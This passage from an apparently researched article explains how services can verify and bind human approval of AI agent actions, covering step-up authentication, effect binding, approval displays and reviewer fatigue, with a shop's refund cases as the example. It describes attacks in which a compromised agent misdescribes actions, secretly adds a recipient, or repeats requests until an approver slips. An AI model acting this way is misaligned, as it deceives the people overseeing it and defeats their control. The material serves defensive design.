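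A service cannot always tell whether an agent has access to a customer's mailbox, and more agents will have it as people hand their email to assistants. It is safer to assume that an agent might read anything sent by email. This also applies to CIBA when the notification goes out by email, which Auth0 lists as an option. The email can safely tell Dana to open an app on the phone, but it should not contain a link that accepts the request, because the agent could follow it.

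A second device is less useful if attackers rarely control the agent's whole machine. Kodathala and colleagues tested their own system and found that a phone had no measurable benefit over a confirmation screen that trusted software displayed on the agent's machine. That screen is safe only if the machine is, so the phone matters more for an agent that can run any command on its owner's laptop than for one limited to a few tools.

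### When to demand it

If the shop demanded fresh proof for every request, customers would soon confirm prompts without reading them. WorkOS suggests reserving step-up verification for actions that destroy data, move money, change who has access or reach customers. Four facts can help the shop decide which of these actions need it.

Whether a prompt is worthwhile depends partly on **the amount**. Suppose one in every 500 refund requests comes from a thief using someone else's session. Without further checks, the expected loss is $4,000 ÷ 500 = $8 on a $4,000 refund and $40 ÷ 500 = $0.08 on a $40 refund. If the delay and annoyance of a prompt cost the shop about $1, the prompt is worthwhile for the $4,000 refund (C), even if it stops only some of the thieves, but not for the $40 refund (B). As with the refund budget, the threshold should apply to the customer's running total.

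A refund to a first-time recipient should trigger step-up verification, because a thief gains little from a refund to the owner's card but a lot from one to a new account. The code should look for the account in the customer's own payment history. An account the shop has paid before on behalf of someone else is still new for this customer.

**A recent change to recovery details.** If someone changed the phone number on an account yesterday, a prompt sent to the new number today may go to a thief. The shop should instead verify the customer with a factor registered before the change, or wait. Request A is a change of this kind.

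How recently a user must have authenticated can depend on how much harm an action could do. In WorkOS's example, an administrator may replace a set of access keys or invite another administrator within two minutes of authenticating, but must always authenticate again before deleting a whole environment and all its data.

The policy engine can combine these facts and return "escalate" when a step-up is needed. The facts should all come from the shop's records and the login token, not from the model.

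### Request C with a step-up

The customer in C signed in at 9:00 with a password and asks at 14:00 to have $4,000 sent to a new bank account. The amount is high, the recipient is new and the login is five hours old, so the policy engine escalates the request.

The enforcement point holds the refund call, and the shop's code sends a CIBA request to the phone that the customer registered last year. The request includes the order, the amount and the last digits of the new account. The customer checks the details and unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint. The authorisation server then issues a token, and the enforcement point confirms that the token names the same customer, records a passkey login within the last five minutes and contains the details of the held refund. The refund goes to a manager only after these checks pass. If the customer refuses or the CIBA request expires, the manager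 never receives the refund and the shop pays nothing.

A verification prompt on the customer's phone stops a thief who has only the customer's laptop, and it also warns the customer that someone is using the account. It does not stop a thief who also has the unlocked phone and knows its PIN. It also does not stop a customer who lies about returning the goods, or an honest customer whom a fraudster has talked into giving the wrong account number, because both can prove who they are.

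A step-up would not stop request D either, because the bookkeeper's identity was never in doubt. It would be more useful when someone tries to change Northfield's bank details in the supplier directory, where a stolen session could do lasting damage.

### Delay, sleep and lost phones

The three specifications define messages and contain no figures on how much fraud step-up verification prevents or how many customers give up. A shop could measure some of this by counting the prompts that customers refuse, the prompts that expire, and the expired requests that customers later repeat. If many prompts expired and those customers never returned, that would suggest the shop is losing honest requests as well as fraudulent ones.

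Some tasks fail because the agent mishandles the interruption. According to WorkOS, a client that does not recognise a request for fresh authentication may pass it to the model as a generic error, and the model may then try another tool. If the shop's store-credit tool has no step-up, the model might offer $4,000 in credit instead. WorkOS recommends that the tool's reply include the agent's next step and an instruction not to retry until the user has confirmed. Clear instructions prevent pointless retries, but the store-credit tool still needs its own check.

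A step-up token that expires quickly also leads to annoying repeated prompts. Bertocci and Campbell suggest that a program keep the older token as well and use it for routine calls. After the check for C, for example, the agent could go back to the customer's ordinary token to track a parcel.

Step-up verification is hardest to use with agents that work at night. Suppose an agent finishes moving a database at 3:00 and needs its owner to prove their identity before it deletes the old copy. The link in WorkOS's design lasts five minutes, so it expires well before the owner wakes up at 7:00. The agent can do other work in the meantime, and its software can send a new request in the morning. CIBA also lets the software request a longer expiry time, but the software should then check the policy again before acting, because a deletion that was safe at 3:00 may not be safe at 7:00 if someone has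 started using the old copy. The owner could give permission before going to bed, but the agent would then lack the fresh proof of identity that step-up verification is meant to provide.

Waiting a few hours for step-up verification does little harm when an action isn't urgent, such as deleting a spare copy, but it could do serious harm when the agent needs to shut down a failing service or block a stolen card. Urgent actions like these may be better without a step-up, provided that they are easy to reverse and the rules limit them tightly.

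Finally, people lose phones, so a service that accepts only a passkey on a phone needs a way to replace a lost passkey. If the shop emails the customer a link to register a new one, anyone who can read the mailbox can register a passkey, including an agent that sorts the mail. The passkey check for C would then be no stronger than an emailed code. Kodathala and colleagues list factor registration among the points an attacker can target, and the shop should treat it as a risky action too. It could apply the same waiting period and notices as for account recovery, and refuse the new passkey for large payouts until the wait is over. An honest customer who has just lost a phone would then wait three days for a refund to a new bank account, although the shop could still send the money to the original card if it is active.

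## Tying an approval to the exact action

Once the customer in C has proved their identity, the refund goes to a manager for approval. If the shop's software records only that the manager approved a refund, a faulty or manipulated agent could use that approval for a larger amount, another customer's order or a different bank account. To prevent this, the shop has to tie the approval to the exact refund the manager saw.

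### Dynamic linking

Banks had the same problem with one-time codes. A criminal who intercepts an ordinary code for a €50 payment to a bookshop could use it to approve a €5,000 payment to themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) addresses this with a rule called dynamic linking. Article 5 requires the payment provider to tell the payer the amount and the payee, generate a code specific to both, accept the code only for that payment, and invalidate it if either detail changes. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, uses almost the same wording in its rules, *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*.

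Kodathala and colleagues model agent approvals on dynamic linking, and also require that a compromised agent be unable to produce the approval itself. But an agent's actions have more arguments that can do harm than a bank payment does. An email, for example, has a subject, a body and perhaps several recipients. In C, an approval that covered only the amount and the bank account would let the agent charge the refund to somebody else's order.

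The approval display has to be just as complete. Kodathala and colleagues replayed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark against a simulated approver that reads the main fields of an approval card and sometimes misses a difference. When the card showed only the payee and the amount, 20% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 6% when it showed every argument.

An approval for C therefore needs effect binding, which makes it valid only for the exact action and arguments the manager approved. It must also work only once and have a time limit. Otherwise the shop could pay the same $4,000 twice, or pay it next month after settling the matter some other way.

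These conditions don't help if the manager agrees to the wrong refund. When the agent writes the text on the approval screen, the manager approves a description that may name a different account from the one in the tool call. A trusted display avoids this because software that the agent cannot influence builds the screen from the tool call itself.

Managers may also want to approve several similar actions at once. A standing grant allows this within stated limits, but the limits need the same protection as a single action, or the agent could loosen them. If somebody disputes the refund later, the shop needs a record that an outsider can verify, since anyone able to edit the shop's database could mark the refund as approved.

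### Request C in Agent Step-Up

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published Agent Step-Up, a design that meets all of these conditions. They acknowledge that its main parts are not new. *SUDP* (2026), for example, had already described how an untrusted agent can trigger a user-authorised operation without gaining any reusable authority.

Agent Step-Up runs as a gateway on a separate machine, which holds the credentials for making refunds. If the shop used it, the manager would register a passkey on their phone, and C would go like this:

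1. The agent's software sends the proposed refund to the gateway, along with an optional explanation in the agent's own words.
2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, the effect descriptor. This lists the function, the kind of effect (here a payment), every argument with its type, all recipients, the requester, the session, the agent and an expiry time. The gateway refuses a call with an argument it does not recognise or with more than one amount. It leaves the agent's explanation out of the descriptor.
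3. The gateway calculates a hash of the descriptor and applies the shop's policy. The policy escalates C, so the gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent only an approval number.
4. The manager opens the gateway's page on their phone. It shows a card, built from the stored descriptor, with the order, the $4,000 and the new account.
5. The manager agrees and unlocks the passkey, which signs a challenge calculated from the hash.
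6. The gateway checks the signature with the manager's public key and keeps it as a receipt.
7. The agent calls again with the approval number. The gateway marks the approval as used, in one step that no other request can interrupt, and executes the descriptor it stored in step 3. If the agent sends the arguments again and they differ from the stored ones, the gateway refuses.

The calculation has two parts:

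*h* = SHA-256(JCS(Δ))

*c* = SHA-256(JCS({*tag*, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*}))

Δ is the effect descriptor. JCS, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, is a published method for writing structured data as text in only one way, so spacing and field order don't affect the result. SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same hash.

The first result, *h*, identifies the refund. The second, *c*, is the challenge that the passkey signs. It contains *h*, a fixed label that marks the signature as an approval (*tag*), the approval number (*id*), a nonce (*n*) and the hash of any standing grant (*g*), which is empty if the manager approves only this refund. Each value keeps its field name because joining bare values can be ambiguous. For instance, 12 followed by 345 and 123 followed by 45 both give 12345.

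If one digit of the bank account changes, Δ changes, and so do *h* and *c*, so the manager's signature no longer matches. The approval number and the nonce tie the signature to this occasion, so it cannot authorise an identical refund tomorrow. On a laptop, the gateway took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the signature, not counting the network or the time the approver takes to decide.

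### The card, the grant and the receipt

Most attacks that succeeded against other designs in the study exploited the display. Some hid the harmful part of an action, some imitated the card's labels, and some relied on two different actions producing the same card. Agent Step-Up's card therefore shows invisible characters, keeps names chosen by the agent separate from its own labels, and lists every recipient in the title. The agent's explanation appears in a closed box marked as untrusted.

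If a customer returns an order in several parcels, the manager can tick "allow similar" when approving the first part-refund instead of approving each one separately. The gateway, not the agent, then writes the standing grant, and the manager's signature also covers the grant's limits because *g* is part of the challenge. Later refunds must match the first in every argument, including the order and the bank account, except that the amount may vary up to a cap and a note may vary up to a set length. The grant has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry time, and it applies to one function in one session. Cumulative limits on the agent's actions still apply, and once the agent reaches one, the gateway requires a new approval even if the grant would allow the action.

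A careless approval does more harm when it creates a grant. In one simulated attack that tried to extend an approval to a new recipient, the option to create a grant reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to 0% with a fairly attentive approver but raised it from 30% to 70% with a careless one. The careless approver had also agreed to the grant's later uses without reading them.

An auditor needs only the receipt and the manager's public key to confirm that the manager's passkey signed this refund. Kodathala's earlier gateway, *aiAuthZ*, could not provide such proof, because it held the same secret key as the user and could have produced the tag itself. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft rather than a standard, proposes a common format for such receipts. It notes that existing formats identify the program that made a call or report that an event occurred, but do not prove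 that a person approved the exact action beforehand.

### Three assumptions behind the proof

Kodathala and colleagues analysed a mathematical model of the protocol with Tamarin, a program that tries to prove a security property for any number of sessions or find an attack that breaks it. In the model, the attacker controls the agent completely, sees everything the gateway returns and can send it any message. Tamarin proved that the gateway executes an action only if the approver agreed to that exact action beforehand, or to a standing grant that covers it. The proof depends on three assumptions:

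- The approver decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the phone's owner can register the first passkey in that person's name.
- The page on the phone shows the card that belongs to the challenge it asks the passkey to sign.

The last assumption is necessary because a passkey signs a challenge without displaying it. Whoever controls the gateway's page could show the manager one refund and collect a signature for another.

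Tamarin found an attack when any one of these assumptions was removed, but some guarantees need fewer of them. An approval works only once even if all three fail, and the signature matches the executed refund as long as the passkey belongs to the right person. If the manager believes a false explanation, the receipt still proves which refund the phone signed, so an auditor can use it to rule out a later substitution, but it doesn't prove that the manager understood the refund.

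The proof also assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway or the phone. It covers the model of the protocol, not the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that implement it, which could contain ordinary bugs.

### When the agent misdescribes the action

Kodathala and colleagues tested Agent Step-Up against weaker designs by turning off one protection at a time in the same gateway. When an approval covered only the session, a scripted attacker succeeded in every trial, both at replacing the approved arguments and at using the approval twice. Neither attack worked against Agent Step-Up. This result follows almost directly from the design, so it mainly confirms that the code works as intended.

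Misleading descriptions are a harder test because they can influence the approver's decision. The experiment used 609 pairs of an ordinary task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo, with the attacker's actions inserted into the correct sequence of calls. The agent described each inserted action as the step the user was expecting. A program played the approver and compared whatever it was shown with what the task required.

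When the agent wrote the approval request, 54% of the attacks succeeded (95% confidence interval 42–65%). With the trusted card, 3% succeeded (0–11%), all using actions the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

The 3% is a best case, because this simulated approver never overlooks anything. Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever the card included it, and 54% of attacks succeeded with or without the trusted card. When the researchers removed the explanation from the card, the figure fell to 5%. A manager needs some reason to approve C, but the shop's code could supply one from its own records, such as the date the warehouse received the returned goods.

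Some agents already send approval requests to a language model instead of a person, so Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 models from nine vendors as approvers. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. The researchers presented each request in three ways, as the agent's description, as a trusted card with the agent's explanation, and as a trusted card without the explanation.

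In one attack, the agent emails a report to the user's boss, as the user asked, but secretly copies in an outsider. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the card. Across all the attacks, the models caught 30% from the description (13–52% for individual models) and 98% from the card (90–100%).

The rates with descriptions were low mainly because an approver can't detect a hidden copy that the description omits. With the card, the models did worst, at 88%, when the attacker had replaced a value with a plausible one. Such substitutions matter for C and D because account numbers look much alike. A card that also shows whether the shop has paid the account before gives the approver more evidence.

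The models refused 16% of the harmless requests when shown the trusted card, and none when shown the description. The researchers had used placeholder text in place of real messages, and the card displayed it. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models objected that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of a report. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. Even so, a fuller card gives an approver more to question, and a shop that adopted one should expect some honest refunds to take longer.

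No people took part in these tests. The researchers chose the simulated approvers' error rates, and a language model's decisions are not evidence of how often a busy manager would notice a changed account number. The results do show that the trusted card contained the information needed to catch nearly all of these attacks and that the agent's description usually lacked it.

### Repeated requests and a second device

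An agent can keep asking until an approver makes a mistake. When the gateway didn't limit requests, this attack succeeded every time against the simulated approver that sometimes misses a difference. Agent Step-Up allows one open request per session and six calls a minute, and it locks the agent out after three refusals. With limits of this kind, the attack still succeeded in 45–60% of trials.

A simple calculation shows why the limits help only so much. Suppose the manager wrongly approves one bad request in five, and each decision is independent. An agent that can ask three times before the lockout then has this chance of getting at least one approval:

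1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 1 − 0.512 ≈ 0.49

Allowing two attempts instead of three would lower this to 0.36, but would also lock out more agents that had made honest mistakes. The shop could instead have a second manager review any request that follows a refusal in the same session.

The phone consistently showed no measurable benefit over a trusted screen on the agent's machine. The two gave the same results in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons, and the other three differed only because the phone version offered standing grants. But no test involved an attacker who controlled the machine's display. The phone version also produced the signed receipt, a benefit that attack rates do not measure. An organisation that runs its agent on a locked-down server and does not need to prove approvals to outsiders could reasonably start with the trusted screen.

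### Approval in ten agent runtimes

Developers usually add approvals through an agent runtime, the software that runs the agent's loop and can pause it. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes. They ran nine with a stand-in for the model, so that a model's choices could not affect the results. They only examined the code of the tenth, OpenClaw.

| Property | Met in full | Findings |
|---|---|---|
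| Effect binding | 3 of 8 mechanisms tested | The OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's code approval and the MCP toolkit passed. Google ADK passed in part. LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and a CrewAI hook failed. |
| Single use | 2 of 7 tested | CrewAI's hook and AutoGen's code approval ask again for every call. In the other five, an approval could take effect twice if the run returned to an earlier saved state. |
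| Limits on repeated requests | 0 of 7 tested | In five runtimes, one turn of the model produced 20 open requests. |
| Trusted display | None, judged from code and documentation | Developers generally have to build their own. OpenClaw supplies a card that handles invisible characters and long text. |
| Verifiable record | None, judged from code and documentation | The runtimes store approvals as unsigned values. |

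The totals vary because CrewAI and AutoGen each have two approval mechanisms, smolagents has none, and not every test applied to every mechanism. The failures also differ in severity. Kodathala and colleagues rated CrewAI's failure as minor because it occurs only if other code written by the developer changes the arguments after approval. In Agno, someone who could resume a paused run could change what it would do. An earlier public report listed versions up to 3.0.9 as affected, but the weakness was still present in 3.1.3, the latest version tested.

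A developer can improve on these defaults. The shop could save the hash of the refund when it asks the manager, keep the approval on a server that the agent cannot write to, and compare hashes just before paying. The audit did not cover the coding tools Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor.

### Google's payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a Google design, ties each approval to a specific purchase. Suppose a customer's shopping agent wants to buy a $60 kettle from a shop. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shop first signs the checkout, which sets out the purchase and its price. The customer then signs two mandates, each containing a hash of the signed checkout. The Checkout Mandate proves to the shop that the agent may buy these items, and the Payment Mandate proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them. If the price changes, the checkout no longer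 matches the hash in the mandates.

The customer reviews and signs the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen whose software must not use a language model. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts, which, along with the mandates, can serve as evidence in a dispute.

Customers can also sign an open mandate, a standing grant that sets limits in advance and lets the agent shop alone. The agent signs the final purchase with its own key, and the shop checks the purchase against the customer's limits. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish. It also forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. A compromised agent could ignore that rule, so companies that check mandates should keep their own record of earlier uses.

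The reference implementation rejected every attempt by Kodathala and colleagues to alter or extend what a mandate covered. They did find two weaknesses outside the mandates themselves. The sample card displays a name the merchant chose, but the mandate is tied to the merchant's identifier, so two merchants could look the same to the customer. Also, a spending budget applies across several purchases only if the developer stores the running total.

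A valid signature doesn't guarantee that the customer wanted the purchase. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) analyses how misleading catalogue entries or tool results can influence the agent before the customer signs anything, so that valid mandates can authorise a purchase the customer did not intend. It lists 48 threats and rates eight as high in at least one way of deploying AP2. Its scanner for such threats has not yet been run against a public AP2 deployment, so the ratings don't measure actual harm.

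### Microsoft's toolkit and a card in the browser

AP2 does not cover request C, in which the shop pays the customer. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released as open-source software in April (Microsoft, 2026), is more general. Microsoft's tutorial *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflows* describes how a rule can pause the agent, notify a person and then continue or refuse according to the answer. The tutorial's sample policy allows actions by default, so a shop that copied it would lose the protection of default denial.

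In June, Microsoft adopted a stricter design for these approvals. It hashes the whole action, accepts each approval only once, fails closed, and does not accept a language model's output as a person's approval. Kodathala and colleagues called it the strongest outside design they tested, and their attempts to change an action after approval failed. The design leaves the display and any limit on repeated requests to the developer's application, and the researchers were able to open 50 requests at once. The approver does not sign the action, so an outsider has to trust the organisation's log.

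Their tests also showed that Microsoft's code writes decimal numbers in Python's format rather than the one JCS prescribes, so three of five sample numbers would produce a different hash in a program written in another language. The mismatch causes valid approvals to fail but doesn't let invalid ones pass. The shop could avoid it by storing $4,000.00 as 400,000 cents.

Agents that operate websites need a different method, because they click buttons instead of making tool calls with named arguments. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval card that shows the recipient, amount and destination. These values come from the web form that the browser is about to submit, not from the button's label. The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the page cannot alter it, and warns the user if they never mentioned the recipient or the amount.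 After approval, the browser checks the outgoing request and blocks it if the recipient or the amount has changed.

Irshad and colleagues tested their card on 13 attacks and 11 ordinary tasks, using five models and 293 trials. Without any confirmation, 78% of attacks succeeded. With a confirmation that took its text from the button's label, 72% still succeeded, and with the card none did. The agents completed 78% of ordinary tasks with the card and 80% without confirmation. However, a program again played the user and refused every action that the card marked as high risk, so the result shows that the browser detected every attack but not whether people would heed the warnings.

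| | Agent Step-Up | AP2 | Microsoft's design | Verifiable Action Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the approval is tied to | Every argument | The checkout signed by the merchant | The whole action | The recipient and the amount |
| Who builds the display | The gateway | A trusted surface | The developer's application | The browser |
| Approver's signature | Yes | Yes | No | No |

For C, the shop could combine Microsoft's design with a card that its own code builds from the refund. If it also needed to prove the approval to outsiders, it would have to add a signature from the manager's phone. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design from November, the service that receives the call verifies such a signature itself before issuing a short-lived token. A payment processor that adopted this design could reject C unless the manager's signed approval was attached, even if someone had taken over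 the shop's gateway. However, the shop cannot introduce this alone, because the processor would have to support it.

### The right action at the wrong time

An action can match its approval exactly and still be wrong because circumstances have changed. Suppose the manager approves C at 15:00, and at 15:10 the warehouse reports that the returned box was empty. The order, amount and account have not changed, so the hash still matches. A short expiry time makes this less likely but does not prevent it.

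*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system called EffectMatch that ties an approval to the relevant state of the business as well as to the action. In its example, blocking a supplier after someone has approved payment of its invoice invalidates the approval. For C, the shop could include the return's status in what the manager approves and check it again just before paying. The shop must choose carefully which facts to include, because if it included the customer's whole record, a new phone number could cancel an approved refund.

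Several harmless steps can also add up to something the user has forbidden. Suppose the shop's owner tells the agent never to share the customer list outside the company. The agent asks to copy the list to a shared folder and gets approval. Later it asks to give a contractor access to that folder. An approval card that shows only the folder and the contractor doesn't reveal that the contractor would get the customer list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a ledger that traces the earlier steps and shows the approver what the pending action would complete. The paper's monitor sharply reduced the number of unsafe effects when it could also block actions.

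Effect binding does not solve request D either. A trusted card would correctly show the account number from Northfield's invoice, and the manager could approve it in good faith. The payment would then go to that account. Agent Step-Up can flag a first payment to an account, which would give the manager a reason to call Northfield before signing.

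## Asking a person to approve

Effect binding ensures that the shop pays exactly the refund the manager approved, but the manager still has to notice if something is wrong with it. Reviewers have to find a rare bad action among many good ones, usually from a few lines of text and with other work waiting. Approving is nearly always right, and wrong refusals are discovered sooner than wrong approvals, so reviewers learn from experience to approve.

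Psychologists studied this problem long before AI agents existed, and *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises their research. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work leaves people to supervise the automation but deprives them of the practice they need to step in. Later studies found that people monitor reliable machines less closely. People also tend to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves, which is called automation bias. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reviews studies of security warnings, which found that few phone users read or understood permission screens and that people accept familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit. With agents, the usual term is approval fatigue, which means that reviewers pay less attention as prompts accumulate.

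### The requester or somebody else

An agent can ask either the person who made the request or an independent reviewer to approve an action. Requesters know what they meant, so they can notice when the agent has misunderstood them or been manipulated. But they will confirm a request they made dishonestly, and probably one they were deceived into making. An independent reviewer can catch both kinds of request if they have the authority to refuse and some evidence that did not come from the requester.

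| Request | What the requester could catch | What an independent reviewer could catch |
|---|---|---|
| A: new email address | A typing error, but not a thief using Dana's session | A thief who cannot prove ownership by some other route |
| B: $40 to the original card | The wrong order or amount | A false claim, though the check may cost more than it saves |
| C: $4,000 to a new account | An amount or account that the agent got wrong | A false claim, if the reviewer checks that the goods came back |
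| D: invoice with a new account | The change of account, if the screen points it out | The fraud, if the reviewer calls the supplier on a number already on file |

### How often people notice

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they don't approve every kind of request as readily.

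To measure carelessness directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing prompts with its own automated checker. Even so, the experiment is large, and few other studies have measured how people respond to a rare bad prompt among many routine ones.

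People did better in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Their answers varied widely by action, with 88% allowing an unrequested call to the airport but only 21% allowing a public post about the user's trip. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, because a traveller might welcome an airport lounge pass they hadn't requested.

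In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked participants about the other ten. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so fewer prompts brought no visible improvement, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. A third group wrote standing rules and blocked about 40%. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan assigned some late recruits only to the third group, so the comparison was not fully random. The three groups felt similarly in control.

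Feeling in control is a poor guide to performance in programming too. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the visible checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants readily noticed defects that made a check fail, and seeing the failure may have made them more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that one visible failure does not keep people careful for long.

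In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice attacks when they have no reason to expect trouble. The 303 participants did realistic tasks, such as choosing a candidate to hire, with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed an attack.

These studies differ too much to average their results, but people seem more likely to notice a bad action when bad actions are common. Bad actions made up more than a third of the actions in Yan's study, while Anthropic's testers each received one among many routine prompts. A shop's manager would probably see them rarely, as the testers did, but with real money at stake.

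### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

Suppose a company's agent proposes 10,000 actions a week, and ten of them are harmful. The numbers in this example are invented. If a person spends 30 seconds on each action, reviewing them all would take about 83 hours a week, or the time of two full-time employees.

Alternatively, fixed rules could select the riskiest 2%, or 200 actions. Suppose these include eight of the ten harmful ones. Reviewers could spend two minutes on each and finish in less than seven hours. The number of harmful actions they catch depends on how attentive they are:

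| Share of harmful prompts that reviewers refuse | Caught when they review everything | Caught when they review the riskiest 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 7.2 |

If reviewers were equally attentive in both cases, they would catch more by reviewing all 10,000 prompts, because two harmful actions are not among the selected 200. But they would probably pay less attention to each prompt in the longer list. If they catch 15% of the harmful actions included when they review 10,000 prompts and 60% when they review 200, they catch 4.8 harmful actions with the shorter list instead of 1.5, in about a twelfth of the time.

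Let *q* be the share of harmful actions that the rules select, and let *d* be the share that reviewers catch among those they see. The shorter list is better when

*q* × *d*(short list) > *d*(everything)

With the rates above, *q* has to exceed 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 25%. A random 2% sample would contain only about 2% of the harmful actions, so the benefit depends on having rules that select risky actions.

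Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, proposes a formula for how reviewers' attention declines. In one version, a reviewer catches every harmful action in the first 25 reviews, then the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. If reviewers start fresh each morning of a five-day week, one person reviewing 40 selected actions a day would catch an average of 94% of the harmful ones, or 7.5 of the eight. Two people sharing all 10,000 actions would each review 1,000 a day and catch about 24%, or 2.4 of the ten. Turan assumed this curve rather than fitting it to data from real reviewers. It also overstates how much fresh reviewers catch, given that Anthropic's testers caught only 17% early on.

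Reviewers also refuse some harmless actions. If they wrongly refuse 5% of them, they will block about 500 a week when they review everything and about ten when they review only the shorter list. At 60% attention, only about 1% of refusals would be correct when people review everything, and reviewers who are wrong that often will soon stop refusing. On the shorter list, a third of refusals would be correct.

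### Making review work

Fixed rules are a good way to choose which requests people review. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends letting agents read data without approval and applying stricter checks to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It warns against relying on a language model to assess risk if the model has read the same untrusted text as the agent, because that text could cause the model to rate a request as low-risk. The shop's policy engine already selects requests for review by escalating them. The approval screen could put several small refunds in one list and show C separately, so that C doesn't look routine.

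Many people also deal with excessive prompts by turning them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told it not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that did not show what a command would do contributed to 31. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. For example, a manager who has approved 20 refunds in a row may not want the next 20 approved automatically.

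Prompts should describe effects as well as commands. Approving "python3 setup.py", for instance, lets whatever is in that file run. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total:

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
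| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and a log of earlier steps added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

When participants saw more evidence, they made fewer unsafe approvals but took about twice as long to decide, which is another reason to ask for approval less often. The benefit of reorganising the same facts is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens could easily be zero. Half of the requests were malicious, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than most managers do.

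A clearer screen can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Some justified accepting wrong answers by saying the agent's process looked reasonable.

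Practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues weighed the risk and scope of an action before granting permission. The researchers recommend making clear whether the action can be undone. The screen for C could state that the shop can cancel the transfer only until 17:00. The researchers also suggest letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. If the manager refuses C because the return looks fraudulent, the agent should not then propose store credit.

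The most useful evidence comes from outside the agent. For D, the shop's code could show that the account on the invoice differs from the one in the supplier directory and put Northfield's known phone number beside it. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that effective warnings interrupt people and take little effort to check.

The system should not approve a request just because the reviewer is away. AWS recommends a deadline after which the request goes to someone else or the system blocks the action. If C expires overnight, the customer waits another day, which is annoying but rarely disastrous. Without a deadline, old requests pile up, and reviewers are tempted to approve them all to clear the queue.

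Reviewers also need to know enough to spot a problem. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing reviewers with relevant expertise, rotating them between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI. Reviewers also need enough standing to refuse, because a junior clerk who has to justify every refusal to an impatient sales director will not refuse many requests.

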